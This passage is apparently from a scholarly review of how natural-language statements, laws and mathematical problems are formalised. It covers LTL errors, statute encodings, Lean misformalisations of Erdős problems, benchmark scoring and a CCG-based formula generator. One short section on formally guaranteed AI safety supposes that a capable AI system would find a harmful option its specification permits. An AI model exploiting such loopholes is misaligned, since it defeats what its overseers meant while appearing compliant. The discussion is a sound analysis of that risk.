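A researcher wrote the first wrong formula. Since G includes the present step, r ∧ G ¬r requires the light to be on and off at the same step, so no trace can satisfy it. Gordon's explanation is that "and" in English often means "and then", so the researcher may have expected the part after ∧ to begin one step later. The correct formula uses an X to delay that part. Nobody would use the English sentence to describe something impossible, so the wrong formula is clearly not a rival reading. The researcher probably understood the sentence as its writers did but encoded it wrongly.

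The second wrong formula lacks the outer G, so it restricts only what follows the first step. If the light is off at the first step, the formula is true whatever happens later, even if the light comes on at the second step and stays on. Gordon connected such omissions with the ambiguity between habits and single occasions, and gave this label to 8 of the researchers' mistakes and 10 of the students'. But someone who meant a single occasion at an unspecified time would need a different formula, F(r ∧ X ¬r ∧ X X r). Greenman and colleagues had put nearly all of these mistakes in a category called "Implicit Global", which suggests another explanation. The writers may have understood the sentence as a standing rule and assumed that the formula would apply at every step without a G, as a rule stated in English does.

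Another researcher formalised the same sentence as F r → X(¬r ∧ X r). In LTL, X counts from the step at which the whole formula is evaluated, which is the first step of the trace, whereas "next" in a story would mean the step after the light came on. Suppose the light first comes on at step 5, is off at step 6 and is on again at step 7. The formula is false, because it requires the light to be on at step 3. Gordon suggests that the researcher expected time to move forward in the middle of the formula, as it does in a narrative.

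Greenman and colleagues had a category for correct formalisations of an unintended reading. Of the 40 mistakes that Gordon examined, they had put only one in that category, a general rule that somebody had translated as a single event. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced people write wrong formulas for sentences they understand, but weak evidence that they understand the sentences differently. Unintended readings may have been rare partly because Greenman and colleagues had revised the wording to make it clear. Most requirements do not get such careful editing, so the proportion of unintended readings could be higher for them.

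Gordon's analysis has limits. Gordon did all the coding alone, with the correct answers in view, though with a second pass several weeks later. A label could apply even if it explained only part of a mistake. The data do not record participants' native languages, and people who learned English later in life may have more trouble with what it leaves unstated. Some mistakes may have been random slips, but Gordon thinks slips cannot explain all of them, because the mistakes with a linguistic explanation are among the most common.

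### Three encodings of the Copyright Act

In late 2020, Australian researchers asked three legally trained research assistants to convert parts of the country's Copyright Act into code. The assistants used Turnip, a language of if-then rules for obligations, permissions and exceptions. A coder first defines terms, which are statements that can be true or false, then writes rules that combine them.

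In the first week, the three assistants worked without contacting each other on four exceptions to copyright infringement, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to draft a shared list of key terms, then worked separately on three other sections, which define copyright and its infringement. Each had up to seven and a half hours per week.

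The researchers wrote a program to compare each pair of coders. It divided the number of terms the two shared by the average number they had used. If one coder defined 40 terms and another 60, and they shared 10, their similarity was 10/50, or 20 per cent. The program did the same for rules. Working by hand, the researchers then made capitalisation and verb tenses uniform, removed words such as "the" from names, and repaired rules that would not run. After these changes, they ran the comparison again.

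| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, before cleaning | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, before cleaning | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The figure of 4.27 per cent makes the three trained coders' readings of the same statute look more different than they were. Much of the difference lay in how they had written names, which the program compared as strings of characters. Cleaning raised the figure to 39.62 per cent, although no coder had changed their mind about the law.

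In the conference commentary *ICAIL 2021*, Morris responds to a talk about the experiment. The researchers attributed the remaining differences partly to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, but Morris objects that they had not shown that the coders interpreted the statute differently at all. Different code may express the same interpretation and may even behave identically.

One reason experts' formalisations differ is granularity, meaning how finely a coder divides the text. In Morris's example of a rule about cars in a park, one coder may define a single term for "car in a park", while another defines "thing that is a car" and "thing that is in a park". The better choice depends on the questions people will ask and on whether other rules need the separate terms. In the copyright experiment, one assistant defined a single term for "research or study" and another defined separate terms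 for research and study. This affects the similarity score, but both versions should give the same answer for a student who copies a chapter to study it.

Turnip also allows several ways to write the same rule. "If A or B, then C" can be one rule with an "or" or two rules, one for A and one for B. Other versions look equivalent but can give different results when facts are missing. The Act gives the owner of a literary work, "other than a computer program", control over certain commercial rentals. One assistant wrote a single rule, with "not a computer program" as a condition. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception takes priority. These versions agree when the facts are complete. Now suppose we know that a work is literary, but not whether it is a computer program. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only when its conditions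 have been established, so the single rule gives no result. The general rule does apply, and the exception does not block it, so the owner has the right.

At least one difference in the experiment looks like a difference in interpretation. For the research exception, the Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. "Shall" normally creates an obligation in Australian law, but one of the three assistants encoded these matters as plain statements, without the operator that marks an obligation. It isn't clear from the code alone whether the assistant took the list to be optional or forgot the operator.

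Morris suggests fixing the interpretation first. The researchers could have told the coders how the rules should behave in particular cases and then tested each encoding on those cases. Any failure would then have been an encoding error. To look for rival readings, they could instead have left the interpretation open, run all three encodings on the same cases, and asked the coders about every case where the answers differed. The researchers ran some preliminary tests based on court decisions, but their similarity scores come from comparing the code.

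They also hold that only courts can settle what a statute means, so they could not say for certain which encoding was correct. Morris disagrees, because people apply laws all the time without waiting for a court. Morris seems to be right that any clearly stated interpretation will do for testing, though this doesn't settle whether the interpretation is correct.

### Whether agreed terms remove disagreement

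The meeting at the start of the second week seems to have worked well. The coders' terms became much more similar, as expected after they had agreed on a list of terms. The similarity of their rules is more informative. It rose only from 0 to about 1 per cent when measured before cleaning, but from 16.85 to 38.72 per cent when measured after cleaning. Morris points out that some of this increase may only reflect the shared vocabulary, since rules consist of terms. With three coders and different sections of the Act each week, it is hard to be more precise.

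People can also agree on a term but disagree completely about what it covers. The parties to an insurance contract have agreed on the term "pollution". Yet of the 60 members of the public who read the story about contaminated sand, 27 said that pollution had caused the disease and 25 said that it had not. If two people from opposite sides had encoded the contract, both could have written the rule "if pollution caused the damage, the policy does not cover it", and a program that compares code would have found the two rules identical.

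Agreeing on terms beforehand therefore removes differences in naming and granularity, but it leaves differences in how coders apply the terms, which comparing the code will not reveal. It could do more if the people in the meeting also tried each term on awkward cases, such as a single building full of fumes. The Australian coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a human must interpret them, so later users at least know that the question is open.

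When three people formalise a text independently and agree, their agreement is some evidence that the text is clear. It is weaker evidence of how a fourth person would read the text if the three first spent two hours settling on a common approach. A team that wants to know whether a text is ambiguous should therefore have its members formalise it separately before they meet.

### One drive, 52 programs

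The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay, John Nelson, Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti compared what programs did rather than their code. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working alone, each wrote a program to find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. All of them had the same data on the car's speed and the speed limits. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

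The programs gave different results for the same drive, so names and programming style can't explain this difference. The rule is about as clear as rules get, and its formalisation appears to be G ¬v, where v means the car is above the limit. But this formula only determines whether the driver ever broke the rule. Issuing tickets requires a count, so the programmers had to decide what to count.

Suppose a sensor that takes one reading per second records a car above the speed limit for 20 seconds, below it for 5, and above it for another 10, never exceeding it by more than 3 miles per hour. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 30 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues 2. If the programmer allows a margin of 5 miles per hour, as many police officers would, the program issues none. Officers using speed guns never have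 to choose between counting readings and counting stretches, because they take only occasional measurements. The text of the law was adequate for them, but it is incomplete for someone who wants to apply it to a continuous record.

A margin may also be closer to the purpose of the law. During the recorded drive, the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers attributed the variation to such choices, including whether to enforce the letter of the law or its intent.

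This is stronger evidence of different readings than the copyright scores. But a range depends only on the two most extreme programs, and a program that issues no tickets could contain a bug.

Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs enforced the limit, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. So these programmers did not think that encoding the rule faithfully was necessarily a good way to enforce it.

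### Programmers, law students and a bankruptcy statute

The programmers in another experiment had more confidence in their work. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a short extract from the United States Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to turn it into a program that advises people in debt. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience.

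The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and similar obligations, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose it because courts agree on one part of its meaning but not another. Courts all agree that each debt needs separate consideration, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan should get advice about both, but they do not agree on a test for undue hardship.

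To check the settled part, Escher and colleagues ran each program on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts. Only 2 of the 15 programs gave correct and complete advice, one from each type of team. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so they never advised that person about student loans. Others treated the listed items as dependent on each other, so someone could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling as a student. One computer scientist told a partner that this "doesn't seem right" but seemed to be what the text said.

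The teams that made the fraud program encoded what they took the words to mean, although no court would accept that reading. The law students mostly made a different kind of error. They described the statute correctly when they talked about it, but the outlines and flowcharts they drew for their partners often did not say what to do about a person with several debts. The computer scientists followed the outlines, so their programs had the same gap. In one team, the law student noticed that the program skipped a question, but the computer scientist answered that any problem lay in the outline, and they left the program as it was.

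Disagreement between partners helped. In the only successful team without a law student, one partner thought the items on the list depended on one another. The other looked up the statute, found an explanation from a consumer law organisation, and persuaded the first partner that they did not. Pairs who divided the legal research had no such arguments, because each partner accepted whatever the other reported.

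Courts disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal appeals courts use the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to continue, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regions, the First and Eighth Circuits, use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so no student loan could ever qualify. Three of the nine teams had found the Brunner standard in their searches but did not use it.

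All six law students did notice the ambiguity, yet five of their teams encoded a single strict test. Three used only the Brunner standard, and two merged the two standards into one that no court applies. The program needed one rule, and they picked the one that was easiest to encode, which was also the harshest on debtors. The sixth team declined to choose and sent users with student loans to a lawyer. The law students also replaced vague phrases with definite ones because they believed that a computer needs clear categories. Many changed "minimal standard of living" to a comparison with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

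Participants did not recognise the errors in their programs. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to put theirs on a website that gives legal advice, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students agreed to the website, but none would have let the program decide cases, explaining that it left out too much. Willingness to share a program is a rough measure of confidence, and students with an afternoon to work on one statute face very different conditions from a company that has refined its tax software over decades. Escher and colleagues think the students' conditions are closer to those of non-profit organisations and weekend programming events, some of which release their legal tools to the public.

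Two of the computer scientists talked at length with their partners about the law, in one case spending more than 20 minutes on the wording of the statute. Both refused to let their programs decide cases. Another, whose partner had explained the statute in less than a minute, wrote that he or she would "always love to share the tool" to reduce the judges' work.

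## What proofs, plans and test scores are worth when the formula has the wrong meaning

Nobody had proved anything about the bankruptcy programs when their makers offered to put them online. Planners, model checkers and proof checkers are much stricter, but they cannot detect that a formula has the wrong meaning, because nothing in their input shows what the user meant.

A model checker guarantees only that a system satisfies a formula, a planner only that a plan satisfies one, and a proof checker only that a proof establishes its statement from accepted axioms. Suppose two users give a robot the same instruction, one meaning φ₁ and the other φ₂, and a formaliser writes φ₁ for both. The planner returns the same plan with the same guarantee to both users, so neither can tell from the result whether the formula matches what they meant.

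The effect is easiest to isolate in mathematics, because checking is strictest there. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the kernel's check from semantic review, in which people judge whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics. A translation into Lean can change a theorem's meaning and still produce a statement that Lean accepts and somebody can prove.

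Protection against cheating does not correct a formal statement that has the wrong meaning. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI models on open problems with a checker called Comparator. Comparator compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement so that it can reject one that proves a merely similar theorem, adds an axiom, or redefines a term to make the statement trivial. If the trusted copy has the wrong meaning, Comparator accepts only proofs of that wrong statement and rejects a proof of the theorem that people wanted.

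### Why search tends to find the wrong version

A few wrong formulas in a large collection can account for most of a program's successes. In a collection of 1,000 formal statements of very hard problems, 50 might be easy because of a mistake. A program that proves 1 per cent of the hard statements and 80 per cent of the easy ones will produce about 50 proofs, 40 of them for statements that nobody meant. If a better program proves half of the hard statements and all of the easy ones, only 50 of its 525 proofs are for mistaken statements. The share of proofs that are for mistaken statements is therefore highest when a program can prove very few of the correct ones, although the better program proves more mistaken statements in total.

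For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems in December 2025. All 700 were marked as open on erdosproblems.com, Thomas Bloom's online collection of Erdős's questions. Human mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the intended problem. The other 50 made up 79 per cent of the correct solutions, although they came from only 7 per cent of the 700 problems.

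Some of these problems were missing a condition on the website or in Erdős's own writing. More often, nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, and it interpreted a technical term in a different but valid sense. Since Aletheia's proofs were in prose, the 50 cases do not give an error rate for formulas. But translating the proofs into Lean would not have revealed the misreadings, because the proofs were already correct for statements other than the intended ones.

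Planners select in the same way, so a planner that minimises travel time under φ₁ will take the shortcut through A whenever it is the fastest route. A person following the same instruction might avoid A out of habit and satisfy both readings without knowing there were two.

### Problem 124: a missing condition

Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant.

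In late November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem prover made by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which left a problem that follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours.

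The Lean statement came from a library of formalised problems that Google DeepMind maintains. According to the library's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the statement contained an extra hypothesis by mistake, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof therefore settles the problem as Erdős wrote it in 1997. It is unclear whether he meant to write it that way. Bloom thinks he may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but calls this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

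### Problem 728: a condition that everyone had to guess

In Problem 728, the question is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Without further conditions, the answer is trivial. If b = n, the gap is a and both products equal a!·n!, so the gap can be as large as we like. Requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, for some fixed ε greater than 0, excludes this solution.

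*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem got its present form. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's statement of the problem was vague at the time. Participants in its forum concluded that Barreto had solved only one version, then agreed on the version they took to be the real problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

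The new theorem is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many solutions in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. People decided that this was the right theorem to prove by considering what would make a sensible and interesting question. Their judgment is good evidence of what Erdős wanted, but not proof.

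### Problem 741: three meanings of "density"

For a set A of whole numbers, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. In Problem 741, A + A has positive density, and the question is whether one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density too.

The density of a set is the value that its share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches as N grows. For the even numbers, it is 1/2. For some sets, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1, the share never settles. It is 1/9 when N is 9, 99 or 999, but close to 5/9 when N is 199 or 1,999, and it keeps moving between these values. Mathematicians call 5/9 the upper density of this set and 1/9 its lower density. "Positive density" can therefore mean that the density, the upper density or the lower density is positive, and the answer depends on which one Erdős had in mind.

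| Meaning of "positive density" | Can one always split A? |
|---|---|
| The share settles at a value above 0 | No |
| The upper density is above 0 | Yes |
| The lower density is above 0 | Open in September 2026 |

A Google DeepMind agent found both answers. In their September 2026 paper, Adamczewski and Bloom list the lower-density reading as open, although Bloom's website marks the problem as solved.

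The "no" and the "yes" are consistent. Take a set A that is a counterexample when the share has to settle. A + A also has positive upper density, so by the "yes" result there is a split in which both sums have positive upper density. If both shares settled, they would settle at those positive values and A would not be a counterexample, so at least one of them never settles. The split fails because that share fluctuates, not because the sums contain too few numbers. A mathematician who cares only about how large the sums are would regard the "yes" as the real answer, but someone who had seen only the literal formalisation would report "no".

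Such choices also affect how many problems an agent can be credited with solving. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom count these as nine statements from seven problems, and only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

### How often formal statements are wrong

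The DeepMind library contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, and *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by the source of the error.

| Source of the error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text was accurate and explicit, but the formaliser translated it wrongly | 252 | A misplaced bracket |
| The text omitted something experts take for granted | 23 | The formula covered every N, but the author meant every sufficiently large N |
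| The text itself was not as intended | 16 | Problem 728 |

Translation errors make up 87 per cent of the total. One formaliser wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, powers above the polynomial's highest have coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Errors like this come from the formal language, as many of the mistakes in the LTL experiments did, rather than from a different reading of the original statement. The proportion may be different for instructions and requirements, because published conjectures are written for readers who care about precision.

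The 291 corrections include only errors that someone has found, so they do not give an error rate. An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements comes closer. It found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only 50 of the 100 were research results, and the rest were textbook facts and simple checks. The audit also covered no open conjectures, which are harder to state correctly because they have no known proof to check the statement against.

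The risk that a formula has the wrong meaning depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about integer sequences, rates this risk as relatively low for its conjectures because their statements use only whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake or misunderstanding in any one definition can change what the statement means.

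The same 100 statements are also used to test AI provers, so the audit shows how wrong formulas affect scores. Four impossible statements limit any system to 96 per cent, and the three weakened ones could give it as many as three undeserved points. The best results were 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean and 66 per cent for DeepMind's own agent. Errors of this size hardly change the overall results, but they could account for the two-point gap between those systems.

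### Choosing one question for a benchmark

Bloom selected the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 that were open on the website. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. When a problem was ill-posed and contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He also chose between the DeepMind library's alternative statements and reviewed the 18 statements that a program had formalised for the benchmark.

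This is single-expert formalisation, but there is good reason for it here, because scores are comparable only if every model attempts the same statement, and Comparator needs one trusted copy. The expert also has to choose the meaning before the attempts. If people could choose the meaning of "density" afterwards, a model would get credit for problem 741 whether it proved "yes" or "no". Preferring the hardest version of a question makes it less likely that a model scores by solving an easy one.

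Whether Bloom guessed Erdős's meaning correctly matters more for some uses of the result than for others. A hard and interesting question tests mathematical ability equally well whoever thought of it. But a historian who wants to know whether Erdős's own conjecture was true needs evidence of what Erdős meant. An engineer likewise needs evidence of what the user meant, because a plan is useful only if it does what that user asked for.

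Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. So AI provers are no longer limited to problems that a mistake has made easy.

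### Scoring against one reference formula

Tests of translation can also reject correct formulas, because they usually compare a model's formula with a single reference formula. Brunello and colleagues give three formalisations of "Every student passed some exam." One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another uses a single property, "passed some exam", and the third says that the student has a sufficient grade in some exam. All three can be correct, but they use different vocabulary, so a direct comparison with one would fail the other two.

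Test designers can avoid this by giving the model a fixed vocabulary, but that doesn't help when a sentence has rival readings. φ₁ and φ₂ use the same three letters, and a solver will correctly report that they are not equivalent. If the reference is φ₂, then φ₁ counts as an error, even though it is a valid reading of the sentence.

Such a test can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it contains 100 instructions with the scope ambiguity of the robot example, each from a different user. Suppose the annotator always writes φ₂, but only 60 of the users meant φ₂ and the other 40 meant φ₁. A model that always writes φ₂ scores 100 per cent, though it is right for only 60 users. A model that correctly works out from context what each user meant scores 60 per cent.

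An alternative is to test whether conclusions that follow from the sentence also follow from the formula. Brunello and colleagues warn that a wrong formula can pass this test, and the robot instruction is an example. Both φ₁ and φ₂ entail that the robot reaches B or C within ten seconds, so both pass a test that checks only this conclusion, whichever formula matches what the user meant. To distinguish them, the test must check whether the robot may enter A on its way to B, and its designer will think of that only after noticing the ambiguity.

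Reference formulas also serve as training data. In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, which makes the model match the patterns in those outputs (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, *Thinking Machines*, 2026). An annotator's habit of choosing wide scope is one such pattern.

The usual measure of error in this training, cross-entropy, shows what should happen to the other reading. For each example, the error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the reference formula. Suppose that annotators disagree, and for sentences of a certain kind they choose φ₂ 70 per cent of the time and φ₁ otherwise. If the model gives φ₂ probability p and φ₁ the remaining 1 − p, its average error is

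−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.7. The model is then best off keeping a probability of 30 per cent for φ₁. If a single annotator always chooses φ₂, the error is just −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training pushes the probability of φ₁ towards zero, however many users mean it.

Real training differs from this calculation because annotators are not perfectly consistent and a model has also seen much other text. But the calculation shows that disagreement between annotators is useful information, which a dataset with one formula per sentence loses unless similar sentences have different annotators. Even a model that has learned the 70 per cent figure will write φ₂ every time if its developers ask only for the most probable formula. The annotator may also be a language model. One wrote both the sentences and the formulas in MALLS, a dataset of about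 28,000 pairs that Brunello and colleagues describe.

### Formal guarantees for AI safety

Some proposals would rest the safety of advanced AI systems on formal guarantees. Brunello and colleagues cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) as an example. The paper combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

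The proof is therefore limited by its specification, as any other proof is. If the specification permits something harmful that its writers did not think of, a system that does it is still provably compliant. A capable AI system is also a powerful search process, so if the harmful option is the easiest way to achieve its goal, the system may well find it. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the specification as a component that needs its own methods, and they do not claim that the verifier solves this problem. They outline several approaches to creating a specification and the technical challenges involved.

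If a proof is valid, any harm must come from the specification, the world model, or a difference between the verified system and the one in use. Ordinary testing cannot narrow the causes this far. How much safety the proof provides depends on the task. "Never exceed this dose" resembles the integer sequences in having few terms and clear definitions. "Do not harm anyone" is vague as well as ambiguous, and proving that a system satisfies one formalisation of it would give little assurance about the others.

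### What people can learn from a wrong formula

A defender of formal methods can reply that even a wrong formula is useful because it is explicit. People can read, criticise and correct it, which they cannot do with an unstated assumption. A statement is also usually much shorter than its proof, so it takes less work to check.

There is good evidence for this in the DeepMind library. Problem 978 was originally whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. Several attempts to formalise it showed that it needed extra conditions, which it now includes. Explicit statements can also settle disputes. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. A formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the library, so nobody could suspect that someone had written the statement to suit the proof.

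However, reading a formula is not always enough. Problem 274 asks about dividing a group, a kind of algebraic structure, into non-overlapping pieces. The formaliser used an existing Lean definition called "Partition", a name that seems to fit. For subgroups, this definition requires only that the pieces generate the group, which is a weaker condition than covering it. A reviewer who read the statement without looking up the definition would probably have approved it.

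Contributors therefore test their definitions as well as reading them. The library has 2,144 test statements, simple facts that should be provable if the definitions are right. DeepMind also runs its provers on the whole collection, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalisations. Search tends to find easy versions of a problem, which helps here because it exposes the mistakes. An engineer could do the same by asking a planner for the easiest plan that satisfies a formula and showing it to the user before a robot carries it out.

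This works best when the mistake makes the task suspiciously easy. Feng and colleagues report that for problem 75, Aletheia found a correct solution to a nontrivial problem. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and the researchers learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated it there.

Inspection also requires someone who can read the formula and knows what it should mean. Problem 728 had a forum of mathematicians to check it, but most people who give a robot an instruction have nobody to ask. When the text is ambiguous, it helps to show the inspector the alternatives. The DeepMind library allows several formalisations of the same claim, and its page on problem 741, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, gives a separate Lean statement for each of the three meanings of "density". The statement that the agent disproved has a note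 explaining that it takes "positive density" literally.

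## Generating several candidate formulas from one sentence

Mathematicians found the three meanings of "density" themselves, but a program would have to find the readings of an instruction to a robot. Fushimi and colleagues wrote such a program for navigation instructions. It parses a sentence in several ways, turns each parse into a formula, and merges formulas that mean the same thing. It outputs a candidate set of every formula that remains a possible formalisation of the sentence, each with a score.

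### Several trees for one sentence

A parser works out how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and a parse tree records one such grouping. Fushimi and colleagues use combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which every word has a category that determines what it can combine with, and on which side. "Reach" combines with a place on its right to form an instruction. "Or" combines with an instruction on its right and then with another on its left. "While avoiding A" needs an instruction on its left, and the running example has two that fit, "reach C" and "reach B or reach C". The sentence therefore has two trees, which brackets can show:

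> within 10 seconds [reach B or [reach C while avoiding A]]
>
> within 10 seconds [[reach B or reach C] while avoiding A]

A translator that returns one formula needs only the highest-scoring tree, but Fushimi and colleagues keep up to 40 trees per sentence. Their parser, depccg, comes from *A\* CCG Parsing with a Supertag and Dependency Factored Model* (Yoshikawa, Noji and Matsumoto, 2017). The parser scores a tree by combining estimates of how well each category suits its word and how likely each word is to depend on a particular other word. The score therefore depends partly on where "while" attaches.

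### Fixed templates, different trees

The second step turns each tree into a formula. *ccg2lambda* (Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this from the bottom of the tree up. Each word or short phrase has a template, and the tree determines the order in which the templates combine. Fushimi and colleagues wrote their own templates for STL, and the running example needs five of them.

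| Words | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| reach X | λI. F(I, X) | be in X at some time during I |
| avoid X | λI. G(I, ¬X) | be outside X at all times during I |
| or | λQ. λP. (P ∨ Q) | do P or Q |
| while | λQ. λP. (P ∧ Q) | do P and Q |
| within T seconds | λP. P(I(0, T)) | use the interval from 0 to T for P |

The symbol λ marks a blank, so λI. F(I, C) is the formula for "reach C" with its time interval I still to be filled in. "Or" and "while" have two blanks each, Q for the phrase on the right and P for the phrase on the left. The phrases they join still have no interval, and "within 10 seconds" later fills in the same one for all of them.

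The next table shows two ways to compose the sentence. "While avoiding A" attaches to "reach C" in the middle column and to the whole choice in the right-hand column.

| Step | Attached to "reach C" | Attached to "reach B or reach C" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(I, C) ∧ G(I, ¬A) | F(I, B) ∨ F(I, C) |
| 2 | F(I, B) ∨ (F(I, C) ∧ G(I, ¬A)) | (F(I, B) ∨ F(I, C)) ∧ G(I, ¬A) |
| 3 | F[0,10]B ∨ (F[0,10]C ∧ G[0,10]¬A) | (F[0,10]B ∨ F[0,10]C) ∧ G[0,10]¬A |

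Both columns use the same five templates. In the middle column, "while" combines before "or", and in the right-hand column the order is reversed. "Within 10 seconds" comes last in both. The middle column ends with φ₁. The right-hand column ends with a formula equivalent to φ₂, since being in B at some time or in C at some time is the same as being in "B or C" at some time.

### Merging and scoring

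The third step converts the results to standard STL and discards any that are incomplete. It then rewrites equivalent formulas into a common form to remove duplicates. For instance, "Reach B and then C and then D" can be bracketed in two ways, but both reduce to the same formula.

When several trees lead to the same formula, the program adds their scores. Suppose three trees score 5, 3 and 2, and the first and third both lead to φ₁. Then φ₁ has a total score of 7 and φ₂ has 3. To turn the totals into probabilities, the program divides each by the sum of all of them:

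p_j = s_j / Σₖ sₖ

Here s_j is the total for formula j, so p is 0.7 for φ₁ and 0.3 for φ₂.

These probabilities always add up to 1, whether or not any candidate matches what the user meant. For example, "Reach B within 10 seconds" produces a single candidate with a probability of 1, even though it is unclear whether the robot may leave B immediately after reaching it.

### A test on twelve sentences

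Fushimi and colleagues tried the program on 12 instructions and listed the valid readings of each by hand. Seven instructions had one reading, and the program returned one formula for each. The other five contained "while avoiding A" where its scope was unclear. These had between two and five readings each, 14 altogether, and the program found all 14 and no others.

The table gives the scores for those five instructions. The last column is the total score of the readings in which "while avoiding A" applies to the whole task.

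| Instruction, in short | Candidates | Highest score | Avoid A throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C, one shared time limit (the running example) | 2 | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| B or C, separate time limits | 2 | 0.863 | 0.137 |
| B, then C | 2 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| B, then C, then D | 3 | 0.934 | 0.006 |
| B, then C or D | 5 | 0.500 | 0.015 |

The result shows that the program works as designed. It is weak evidence of how often the program would succeed with real users, because the people who wrote the templates also wrote the sentences and decided which readings were valid. Fushimi and colleagues present the test as a set of case studies and say that a larger benchmark is still needed.

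### What the scores measure

It is tempting to drop candidates with very low scores. For "B, then C", the two candidates are

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C ∧ G[0,15]¬A), with a score of 0.990, and

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C) ∧ G[0,25]¬A, with a score of 0.010.

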